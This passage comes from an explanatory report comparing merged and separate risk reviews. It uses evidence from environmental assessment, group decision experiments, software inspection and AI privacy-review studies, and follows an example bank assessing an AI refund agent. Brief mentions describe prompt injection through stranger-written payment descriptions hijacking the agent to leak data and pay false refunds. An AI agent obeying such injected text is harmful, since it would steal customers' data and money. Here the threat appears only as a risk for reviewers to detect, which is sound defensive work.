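The two procedures also differed in ways other than formality. One dealt with draft laws, which ministers may already have promised to pass, while EIA deals with projects, where officials can move a road or restrict working hours without giving up the whole scheme. EIA was also required by law, which practitioners considered the main reason for its effect. A comparison of only two procedures can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the degree of integration.

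This problem affects nearly all the international evidence. Fischer observes that officials are more likely to attempt an integrated assessment the higher the level of the decision, partly because projects require much more detailed data than policies do. Merged assessments therefore deal mostly with laws and policies, while separate ones deal mostly with plans and projects:

| Procedure | Decision | Effects covered | Reported influence |
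|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch e-test | Draft laws | Several kinds | Few changes to decisions |
| Policy appraisal in the EU and UK | Laws and policies | Usually several kinds | Often symbolic |
| Dutch EIA | Projects | Environmental | Rather effective |
| Environmental assessment in the EU and UK | Plans and projects | Mainly environmental | Mixed |

The rows on the EU and UK draw on Russel, Turnpenny and Jordan, in *Mainstreaming the environment through appraisal*. In their wider research programme, they sampled 75 appraisals of policies, 50 environmental assessments of plans and programmes, and 50 EIAs of projects, from the European Commission down to British local authorities. They found that officials used appraisals inconsistently to bring environmental knowledge into decisions, and that the appraisals had little impact on final policy decisions. From the literature, they conclude that many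 policy appraisals serve to justify a choice already made, while environmental assessments of plans and projects have a more mixed record. This difference could mean that merging weakens assessment, but it could equally mean that ministers are harder to influence than planning officers.

The European Commission uses a single impact assessment to cover the economic, social and environmental effects of its draft directives and other policies, so environmental and economic aims compete in the same document. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of the literature on five countries, cites studies by Jacob and colleagues and by Adelle and Weiland. Both found that integrated assessments tended to concentrate more on regulatory burdens and economic competitiveness than on equity or the environment. These findings are about a type of assessment that several governments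 use, so they are less certain to apply to the Commission's own version.

The English evidence is similar. Fischer cites a 2012 paper in which he and Therivel suggested that environmental values ultimately tended to give way to economic ones in sustainability appraisals. He describes the evidence as "emerging", and it has no comparison group. Environmental concerns are often overridden even when they have their own assessment, since EIA has rarely reversed a decision. Researchers would therefore need to know whether this happens more often after a merger.

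Costs to business are usually measured in money, while damage to a landscape or a community is not, and the Scottish Government's review reports that assessors neglect effects they can't easily price or compare. When a cost-benefit analysis then gives its result as one sum of money, the omission is hard to see. Fischer has a similar worry about the ecological footprint, which expresses many effects as one area of land. A single figure is easy for officials to use, but it can hide how uncertain the underlying estimates are.

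Adding subjects also creates a problem that the Scottish review calls the "detail paradox": each additional objective reduces the weight of all the others. If an assessment weights every objective equally, the environment counts for half of the result when there are two objectives and a twentieth when there are 20. Bondemark and colleagues saw a similar effect in Swedish transport plans, which had so many goals and subgoals that each became much less useful for guiding decisions. A bank that expanded its risk form from four subjects to 12 could weaken its security review in the same way, even if it kept every security question.

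Professional habits may add to the imbalance. Russel and colleagues point out that an economist may see an appraisal mainly as a way to use resources efficiently, a civil servant as a set of rules to follow, and a politician as a way to manage conflicting pressures. They can complete the same document without agreeing on its purpose.

The Scottish Government's review started from the assumption that the literature would support integration, but it found a more complicated picture. In one of its better examples, Irish officials considered combining several separate checks on how policies would affect poverty, gender and equality. They decided that integration was too difficult in the short term and that the separate checks should be fully working first, with better coordination and a screening stage. This is sensible advice for a company whose ethics review exists mostly on paper, since the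 security and privacy teams would have no working ethics process to merge with.

### Merging and the balance of power

Fischer concludes that the right arrangement depends mainly on who has power. A round table, where representatives of different interests work out a common assessment, can succeed if the participants are open to different solutions. He cites a waste management strategy for Vienna and regional plans in the German state of Brandenburg as cases where this happened. Waste management also has a narrower purpose than spatial planning, which makes the subjects easier to combine.

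He expects a round table to fail in fields such as transport planning, where some departments are much stronger than others and can steer the common report. If the assessments stay separate, an independent evaluator can compare the environmental, social and economic findings before anyone has negotiated over them.

The same reasoning explains why a merger can look successful to those in charge. A minister who receives one agreed report has less to read and no open conflict to settle. The group most likely to notice a problem has just signed the report, after its objection disappeared during the negotiations.

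However, a separate assessment protects a weak interest only if somebody has to respond to it. The Scottish Government's review describes a Dutch health assessment of a national approach to obesity. The assessment recommended examining restrictions on food advertising and rules for food labels. The group preparing the approach, which included the food, drink and catering industries, left both subjects out because it had committed itself to self-regulation. The public health officials later rejected the assessment too, saying it lacked rigour. In Ireland, a Traveller community instigated a health assessment to change the local authority's accommodation policy, but it led to little political action.

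Both stand-alone assessments failed. In a merged assessment, the same recommendations might have been ignored sooner and more quietly, but it could hardly have achieved less. The health specialists lacked a decision-maker who had to accept their findings or explain publicly why not. The FTC's order imposed a weaker, internal version of that duty on Meta by requiring it to record the safeguards it had rejected.

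Merging can also help weaker groups if they merge with each other. Fischer lists this as an argument for merging, since advocates of different social and environmental causes may find it easier to get a hearing together. The Scottish review adds that some combinations are more natural than others, such as health with equality or health with the environment. Neither source tests the idea, but it suggests another way the bank could combine its reviews. A joint ethics and privacy review could put two small teams behind one objection. Adding the product manager would probably have the opposite effect, because the manager wants the launch and usually has more influence than both teams.

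Power relations inside a company also vary from case to case. If the bank's security, privacy and safety teams have similar standing and no stake in the launch date, they can reasonably write a joint analysis of prompt injection. The same teams may need to write separate conclusions on a product the chief executive has already announced.

### When "integration" means less review

Governments also combine assessments to save time and money. This is usually called streamlining, which can mean anything from removing duplicate forms to removing the assessment itself. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues argued for integration partly because they feared that governments would otherwise make their own cuts to reduce developers' costs.

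Bond, Pope and colleagues (2013), in *Impact assessment*, examined five years of such changes in Canada, South Africa, the UK and Western Australia. They asked whether the changes had damaged four benefits that supporters claimed for EIA in 1982: consistent and fair treatment, early warning of problems, better links between environment and development, and public involvement. They concluded that streamlining had harmed some of these benefits, particularly in Canada and the UK.

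Canada's reform was the most drastic. Under the 1995 law, virtually all federal projects went through some form of assessment. A new law in 2012 limited screening to projects designated by regulation and let officials decide which of those needed an assessment. It also gave Indigenous groups and other citizens fewer opportunities to take part, and its shorter deadlines were hardest on isolated northern communities. In South Africa, a presidential commission named delays from environmental impact assessment as one of three main risks to large infrastructure, and a 2013 bill proposed a faster route for "special projects". Morrison-Saunders and colleagues add that England removed opportunities for public participation from sustainability appraisal, and that Western Australia abolished the right to appeal against the chosen level of assessment.

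Bond and colleagues picked these places because they knew them well, not as a representative sample, and they did not measure whether assessments had become less effective at changing decisions. They acknowledge that improvements in practice could have outweighed the losses. The Canadian and Australian changes above reduced the number of projects officials examined or other people's chances to object, but none required anyone to combine two kinds of assessment.

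Merging assessments could often save only a modest amount of money. Bond and colleagues cite a study in which EIA cost between 0.01% and 5% of a project's budget in most countries, and seldom more than 1%. If a merger halved an assessment that cost 1%, the developer would save 0.5% of the budget, so the time saved must usually be the bigger attraction. EIA may still be poor value despite its low cost, since developers in an Australian study believed it had brought significant environmental improvements in only 11% of cases.

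A reform can merge assessments and make cuts at the same time, which makes its effects hard to interpret. In 2022 a British bill proposed replacing both EIA and the environmental assessment of plans with "Environmental Outcome Reports". Fischer wrote about the bill that year, and the University of Liverpool lists another 2022 article by him that asks whether "simplification" has become an international trend. Meta's changes also mixed merging with cuts, because the company eliminated more than 100 jobs in its risk teams less than six months before it announced its single Risk Review.

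Suppose each of the bank's four reviews takes ten days, including three spent describing the refund agent. The reviews take 40 days in all. If the teams share one description, they save nine days and still spend 28 days examining the agent, for a total of 31. If the bank then announces that its new integrated review will take 20 days, the teams have to cut another 11 days from the examination, leaving 17. Sharing the description accounts for none of that 39% cut in the time spent looking for problems.

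## Do specialists, generalists or mixed groups find more problems?

How much the bank would lose by cutting those 11 days depends partly on how its reviewers spend the remaining 17. They could work alone, discuss the agent as a group, or each look for a different kind of problem. Psychologists and software engineers have compared such arrangements in experiments since the 1980s. They chose who worked in which arrangement, so they could separate the effect of the arrangement from differences in budget or legal backing, which researchers studying English planning could not do. But many participants were students, and few were assessing AI.

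### Facts that only one reviewer knows

A joint session on the refund agent can work only if the specialists tell one another what they know. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group must choose among several options. The experimenters give some facts to everyone and each remaining fact to only one person. The shared facts favour the wrong option, so the group can find the best one only by combining what each member knows.

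Suppose all four of the bank's reviewers know that the agent did well in a trial, that customers liked it and that its supplier passed a security audit. Only the security reviewer knows that strangers write the payment descriptions. Only the privacy reviewer knows that the agent can read a customer's whole account history, and only the safety reviewer knows that nothing limits how many refunds it can pay in a day. Each fact looks manageable alone, so all four reviewers start out in favour of launching. Together, the facts mean that a stranger could use the agent to steal both data and money.

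In the original experiment, Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 228 students to read about three fictional candidates for student president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had the most good qualities. In some groups every member read all 16 facts about each candidate. In others each member read only ten, which the researchers had selected to make candidate B look best:

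| Candidate | Full profile (good, neutral, bad) | What each member read (good, neutral, bad) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 5, 1 |
| C | 4, 8, 4 | 1, 8, 1 |

The four members of such a group still had every fact about A between them, and the researchers had told them that the others might know things they did not. When every member had all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with 18% of 38 groups when the facts were split. Discussion increased support for the wrong choice, B, from 61% to 75% in the groups described in the table.

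Some of the 38 groups had a different split of information, which made half the members favour B and half favour C. Stasser and Titus expected the disagreement to bring out more facts, but these groups did no better. In all seven split-information groups that chose A, at least two members had preferred A from the start.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 experiments of this kind in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how many of the privately held facts came up, but 0.25 with how far the discussion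 concentrated on them. It therefore seems more important for the bank's reviewers to mention every such fact than to discuss a few at length.

### Why experts in one room don't pool what they know

Part of the explanation is simple probability. If *n* people know a fact and each has a probability *p* of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

If *p* is 30%, a fact that all four reviewers know comes up in 76% of meetings, but a fact that only one of them knows comes up in 30%. The danger at the bank depends on three facts, each known by a different person. If the facts come up independently, all three come up in fewer than 3% of meetings.

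People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and to discount those that don't. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt replaced discussion with a written record of all the facts, and participants still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. Nicholson and colleagues cite a less pessimistic calculation by Faulmüller and others that this tendency alone would make almost half of groups fail. On either estimate, a complete file of everyone's findings would not be enough to ensure that a group succeeds.

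Raising an unwelcome fact can also hurt a person's standing with colleagues. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, people judged a partner more competent when the partner confirmed their preferences. If colleagues already support the project, the bank's privacy reviewer may gain more respect by repeating the good trial results than by bringing up the account history.

These problems are likely to be worst in a meeting of specialists. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, in which Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, found that teams shared more when their members were similar and already knew much the same things. Teams whose members knew different things shared less, although they had more to gain from sharing. This is a problem for supporters of merging, because the main reason to bring the four specialists together is that they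 know different things.

Teams that shared more tended to perform better, with an overall corrected correlation of 0.42. The correlation was higher when people rated the team's performance (0.51) than when researchers used objective measures such as profits (0.21). Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from raters' favourable impressions of talkative teams.

Stronger incentives don't seem to help much. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid people for choosing the best candidate, but the groups still did worse than random guessing. Nicholson and colleagues report that accountability to an outside audience improved neither the exchange of information nor the decision. The bank would probably gain little by telling the reviewers to try harder or by having them present their joint conclusion to a committee.

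### Better ways to run the meeting

In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, groups that exchanged facts before preferences solved the hidden profile 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that began with preferences. The bank could ask each reviewer to submit facts in writing before anyone proposes a rating. This would take almost no extra work, although 60% of the groups that exchanged facts first still failed.

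It also helps if people know each other's expertise. Researchers writing for Social Science Space gave one member of each group more information than the others. The groups discussed privately held facts much more thoroughly when most members knew who that person was. A chair could introduce the privacy reviewer as the person who checked the agent's data access, and ask for those findings directly.

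Nicholson and colleagues also report that forced ranking, in which the group has to put all the options in order, improved both the exchange of facts and the decision. The bank's reviewers could rank a full launch, a launch with a £50 refund limit and a postponement, instead of voting only on a full launch.

Dissent has a more mixed record. A real minority view improved decisions, but assigning each member a candidate to defend brought out more facts without improving decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group, made better decisions but had more personal conflict, which could make people less willing to carry out the decision. Separate reviews could produce real dissent without assigning anyone to disagree, provided that the specialists reach their own conclusions before they meet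 and at least one of them objects to the launch.

Nicholson and colleagues tested an exercise based on the premortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Members of a hiring panel imagined that their choice had turned out badly, then reconsidered it. Across two studies, the exercise improved information sharing and the decision. At the bank, the chair could ask each reviewer to imagine that it is next June and the agent has paid out £2 million in false refunds, and to explain how it happened.

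A permanent mixed team may have an advantage over specialists who meet once. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a murder mystery and asked them to identify a suspect. Strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups with at least two people who knew each other did best when the critical clues were divided among the members. The familiar groups pooled their clues, while the strangers tended to combine their individual opinions. This is one of the few experimental results that favour merging assessors into one team.

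Separating advice from decisions might also help. The National Communication Association's *Why Can't Groups Focus on New Information?* (2009) reports that having some people decide and others advise may increase attention to what individuals know. The independent data protection officer already serves as an adviser, and the bank could give its other specialists the same role.

Hidden-profile experiments exaggerate the difficulty of an ordinary review, because researchers design them so that individuals start with the wrong preference. A security reviewer who has stolen money from a test account needs no help from colleagues to stop a launch. The experiments apply best to dangers that come from a combination of facts that look harmless separately, but these are also the dangers that supporters of merging most want to catch.

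### Reviewers who look for different defects

Software engineers have studied software inspection, a task closer to risk review, in which several people read a specification or a program and list its defects. Researchers can measure the detection rate by using documents whose defects they already know.

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, put 48 graduate students into 16 teams of three. Some reviewers searched however they liked, and some used a general checklist. The rest followed different procedures, each designed to find a particular class of defect. Teams using these procedures found more defects than the others. Their members were better at finding the defects they were looking for and no worse at finding the rest. Reviewers with the checklist did no better than those who searched however they liked, which suggests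 that a company may gain little from a merged review that consists mainly of one long form.

The teams then met to combine their lists. The meetings produced no net gain, because the new defects people found there only offset those they had noted earlier but failed to report.

In perspective-based reading, a related technique, each reviewer takes the position of someone who will use the document. A tester writes test cases from it, a designer sketches a design, and a user works out how to carry out typical tasks. The reviewers record a defect wherever the document is too vague, incomplete or contradictory to do this. At the bank, one reviewer could use the agent's description to write a payment message that hijacks the agent. Another could trace a single customer's data from start to finish, and a third could write pairs of refund requests in fluent and halting English.

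In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), Basili, Green and colleagues tested the technique on professional developers at NASA. The developers read requirements documents with their usual method and then from an assigned perspective. Every statistically significant difference favored perspective-based reading, but it helped more with general documents than with NASA's own. The developers may have fallen back on old habits when they read familiar material. The researchers calculated team results by combining the problems listed by people who had read alone, so these results apply more to reviewers who work separately and pool their findings than to teams that meet.

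Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (2001) obtained a stronger result in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-Experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-Based Reading of Code Documents*. In three studies with 60 developers at Bosch Telecom, teams using perspective-based reading found more defects than teams using checklists, and with less effort per defect.

Other researchers found no benefit from specialisation. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated the experiment by Porter and colleagues in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*. The specialised procedures did no better this time, but as in the original experiment, meetings did not improve detection. In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (2000), Regnell, Runeson and Thelin had ten students take the perspective of a user, ten that of a tester and ten that of a designer. The three groups did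 not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones.

This last result matters because the technique depends on reviewers finding different things. Suppose a document has 30 defects and each of three reviewers finds 12:

| Overlap between the reviewers | Defects found by the team |
|---|---|
| All three find the same 12 | 12 |
| Their findings are independent | 23.5 on average |
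| They overlap as little as possible | 30 |

Assigning each reviewer a perspective is meant to move a team to a lower row of this table. If reviewers with different perspectives find much the same defects, the bank would do equally well with three people who read independently however they liked.

The null results are weaker evidence against real specialists. A student who spends an afternoon reading as a tester has the same knowledge as before, whereas a security specialist has seen attacks that other reviewers have never heard of. The bank can therefore learn more from these experiments about how to instruct its reviewers than about whether it could replace its specialists with generalists.

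### Non-specialists assessing AI

The closest test of generalists in AI review is *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a privacy experiment with 24 people who develop AI products in industry and were not privacy experts. Each assessed one of two imagined products, either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a feature that chooses the audience for a social media post. They had 25 minutes to describe the three most important privacy risks and 15 minutes to plan how to reduce them.

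All of them followed the same steps. They listed the product's uses and misuses, worked out what data it needed, and chose risks from a list of 12 types. Half, chosen at random, did this in a document template. The others used a version in which a language model, GPT-4.1, suggested misuses and risks and asked questions to prompt ideas for safeguards. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) without knowing which version had produced them:

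| Statement that experts rated | With AI suggestions | Template only |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Non-specialists with AI help could produce assessments that experts thought respectable, though their plans were weaker than their descriptions of risks. Better writing may explain some of the gap, since the AI suggestions improved the clarity of the risk descriptions more than any other quality. The suggestions may also have included more dramatic examples, which would raise the ratings for impact.

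Participants were less good at judging their own work. They rated their safeguards as effective for 56 of the 72 risks, but the experts' average rating for effectiveness was 3.86, just below "slightly agree". The two versions differed greatly in quality, yet participants found them about equally easy to use, with usability scores of 76.0 and 75.6 out of 100. A company that asked product teams whether they liked a new review tool would have missed the difference in quality.

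The experiment can't show that generalists detect as many risks as specialists. Everyone had to name exactly three risks, and nobody had a complete list to compare them with, so the experts rated only what was in the reports. Lee and colleagues did not ask privacy specialists to write reports for comparison, and no group worked without a tool. A practitioner who tried an early version complained that the AI "didn't think outside the box as much as like a professional would". Newer models may do better, but if a company gives all its reviewers the same model, they could all miss the same risks.

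The classroom study by Johnson and Heidari is weaker evidence, but it covered risks other than privacy. Students completed the exercise and the questionnaires before and after it in one 80-minute class. Half of them changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Their average level of concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and their rating of machine-learning experts' responsibility for dealing with harm rose from 4.24 to 4.50. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many students would have changed their answers after an ordinary discussion.

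The students' comments show that people who only play a role in a mixed team can lack the knowledge that role requires. One technical student did not understand the legal terms in the form, and others said they lacked the expertise to answer. Another student wanted the Canadian questionnaire to show which answers would have led to a lower score. That feature would help people understand the scoring, but it would also make it easier to choose answers that keep the score below a threshold.

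A third project, described in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2025), focused on designing a better impact assessment template. The team developed it with 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in such assessments, then had 15 interns try it for a week. They used the trial to learn about the template's strengths and limitations, not to compare it with specialist review.

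Together, these experiments support letting reviewers search separately and then share their findings in a structured way, but this is an inference from related tasks. The group experiments measured how people combine facts they already have, the inspection experiments measured how people search for defects, and the privacy experiment compared two tools for people working alone. None of them compared separate specialists with a merged team on the same AI system by counting the real problems each found.

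### How an organisation can test its own reviews

The bank could fill this gap itself, most directly by planting problems. Someone outside the review teams adds realistic faults to a copy of the agent and its documents, and the reviewers examine the copy without knowing where the faults are. Some faults should fall within one specialty and others span two, such as a payment description that triggers a data leak. The bank then counts how many of each kind the reviewers find, along with any false alarms.

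A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 13 of 20 planted problems, the detection rate is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. To have a good chance of confirming an improvement from 60% to 75%, the bank would need about 150 independent problems for each arrangement. Several banks could reach that number by sharing test cases. The result would still depend on how realistic the planted problems are, since reviewers may be good at finding the kinds of problem that colleagues think of planting.

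Blind parallel reviews use real systems instead. The bank would give the same agent to a merged team and to separate specialists, with equal total working hours and no contact between them. Independent experts would then judge the findings without knowing which arrangement had produced them, as in the privacy experiment. Without equal hours, four separate reviews would seem better just because they took longer. The bank should repeat the comparison on several systems with different people, so that one brilliant reviewer doesn't decide the result.

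A cheaper test measures the effect of the meeting by comparing the final report with the list of problems each reviewer handed in beforehand. Suppose the lists contain 20 different serious problems, and the report contains 17, three of which are new. The reviewers added three problems at the meeting and dropped six from their lists. If the bank kept only the final report, it might credit the meeting with all 17.

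When an incident happens after release, the bank can trace it back to the review. The right remedy depends on where the problem slipped through:

| What the bank discovers | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The fault entered after the review | Reopen the review when the system changes |
| Nobody examined that part of the system | Assign the connection to a named person |
| A reviewer noticed the fault but left it out of the report | Collect written findings before the meeting |
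| The report included the fault, but managers accepted it | Change who can hold up a release |

Investigators who know the outcome may think the fault should have been obvious. To limit this bias, the bank could mix the old review files with files from systems that had no incident, and ask outside specialists to pick out the dangerous systems.

Besides counting the problems found, the test should compare the planned agent with the released one to see whether the findings changed anything. If a merged review finds more problems but leads to fewer changes than separate reviews did, its findings may be trivial, or product managers may find the merged report easier to ignore.

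### Estimating how many problems nobody found

Two parallel reviews also allow a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some of the fish in a lake, release them and count how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 12 problems and another finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or one third. If it finds a third of all problems, then its 10 must be a third of the total:

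*estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30*

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different problems, so an estimated 12 remain unseen. The answer is very sensitive to the overlap:

| Problems in common | Different problems found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 40 | 21 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |

Someone therefore has to judge carefully whether two differently worded findings describe the same problem. Both teams also have to examine the same version of the system.

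The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that a problem one team has found is no easier or harder than any other for the second team to find. Specialists break this assumption because they look for different things. Suppose the agent really has 30 problems, 15 in security and 15 in privacy:

| | Security problems found | Privacy problems found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | 11 | 1 | 12 |
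| Privacy team | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The teams would probably have only about one problem in common, so the formula would give 12 × 10 ÷ 1 = 120 problems. The teams have found 21, so the bank would believe that 99 remained when there were only nine. With no overlap, the formula would require dividing by zero. The overlap is low because the teams divided the work sensibly, but under the formula it implies that both teams are missing nearly everything.

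Shared blind spots cause the opposite error. If both teams use a form that covers only 12 of the 30 problems, one team might find all 12 and the other might find 10 of those. The estimated total would then be 12 × 10 ÷ 10 = 12, implying that no problems remain when 18 do. If the teams are specialised and also share blind spots, the two errors may partly cancel, but the bank could not tell from the estimate whether they had.

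A better design uses two teams with the same mix of specialists, or two security reviewers who work independently, and makes a separate estimate for each kind of risk. Even then, the estimate is usually too low because some problems are harder to find than others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared such estimates with the known defects in real inspections. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. If the bank has only two comparable teams, a high estimate is a reason to keep looking, but a low one isn't enough to justify a launch.
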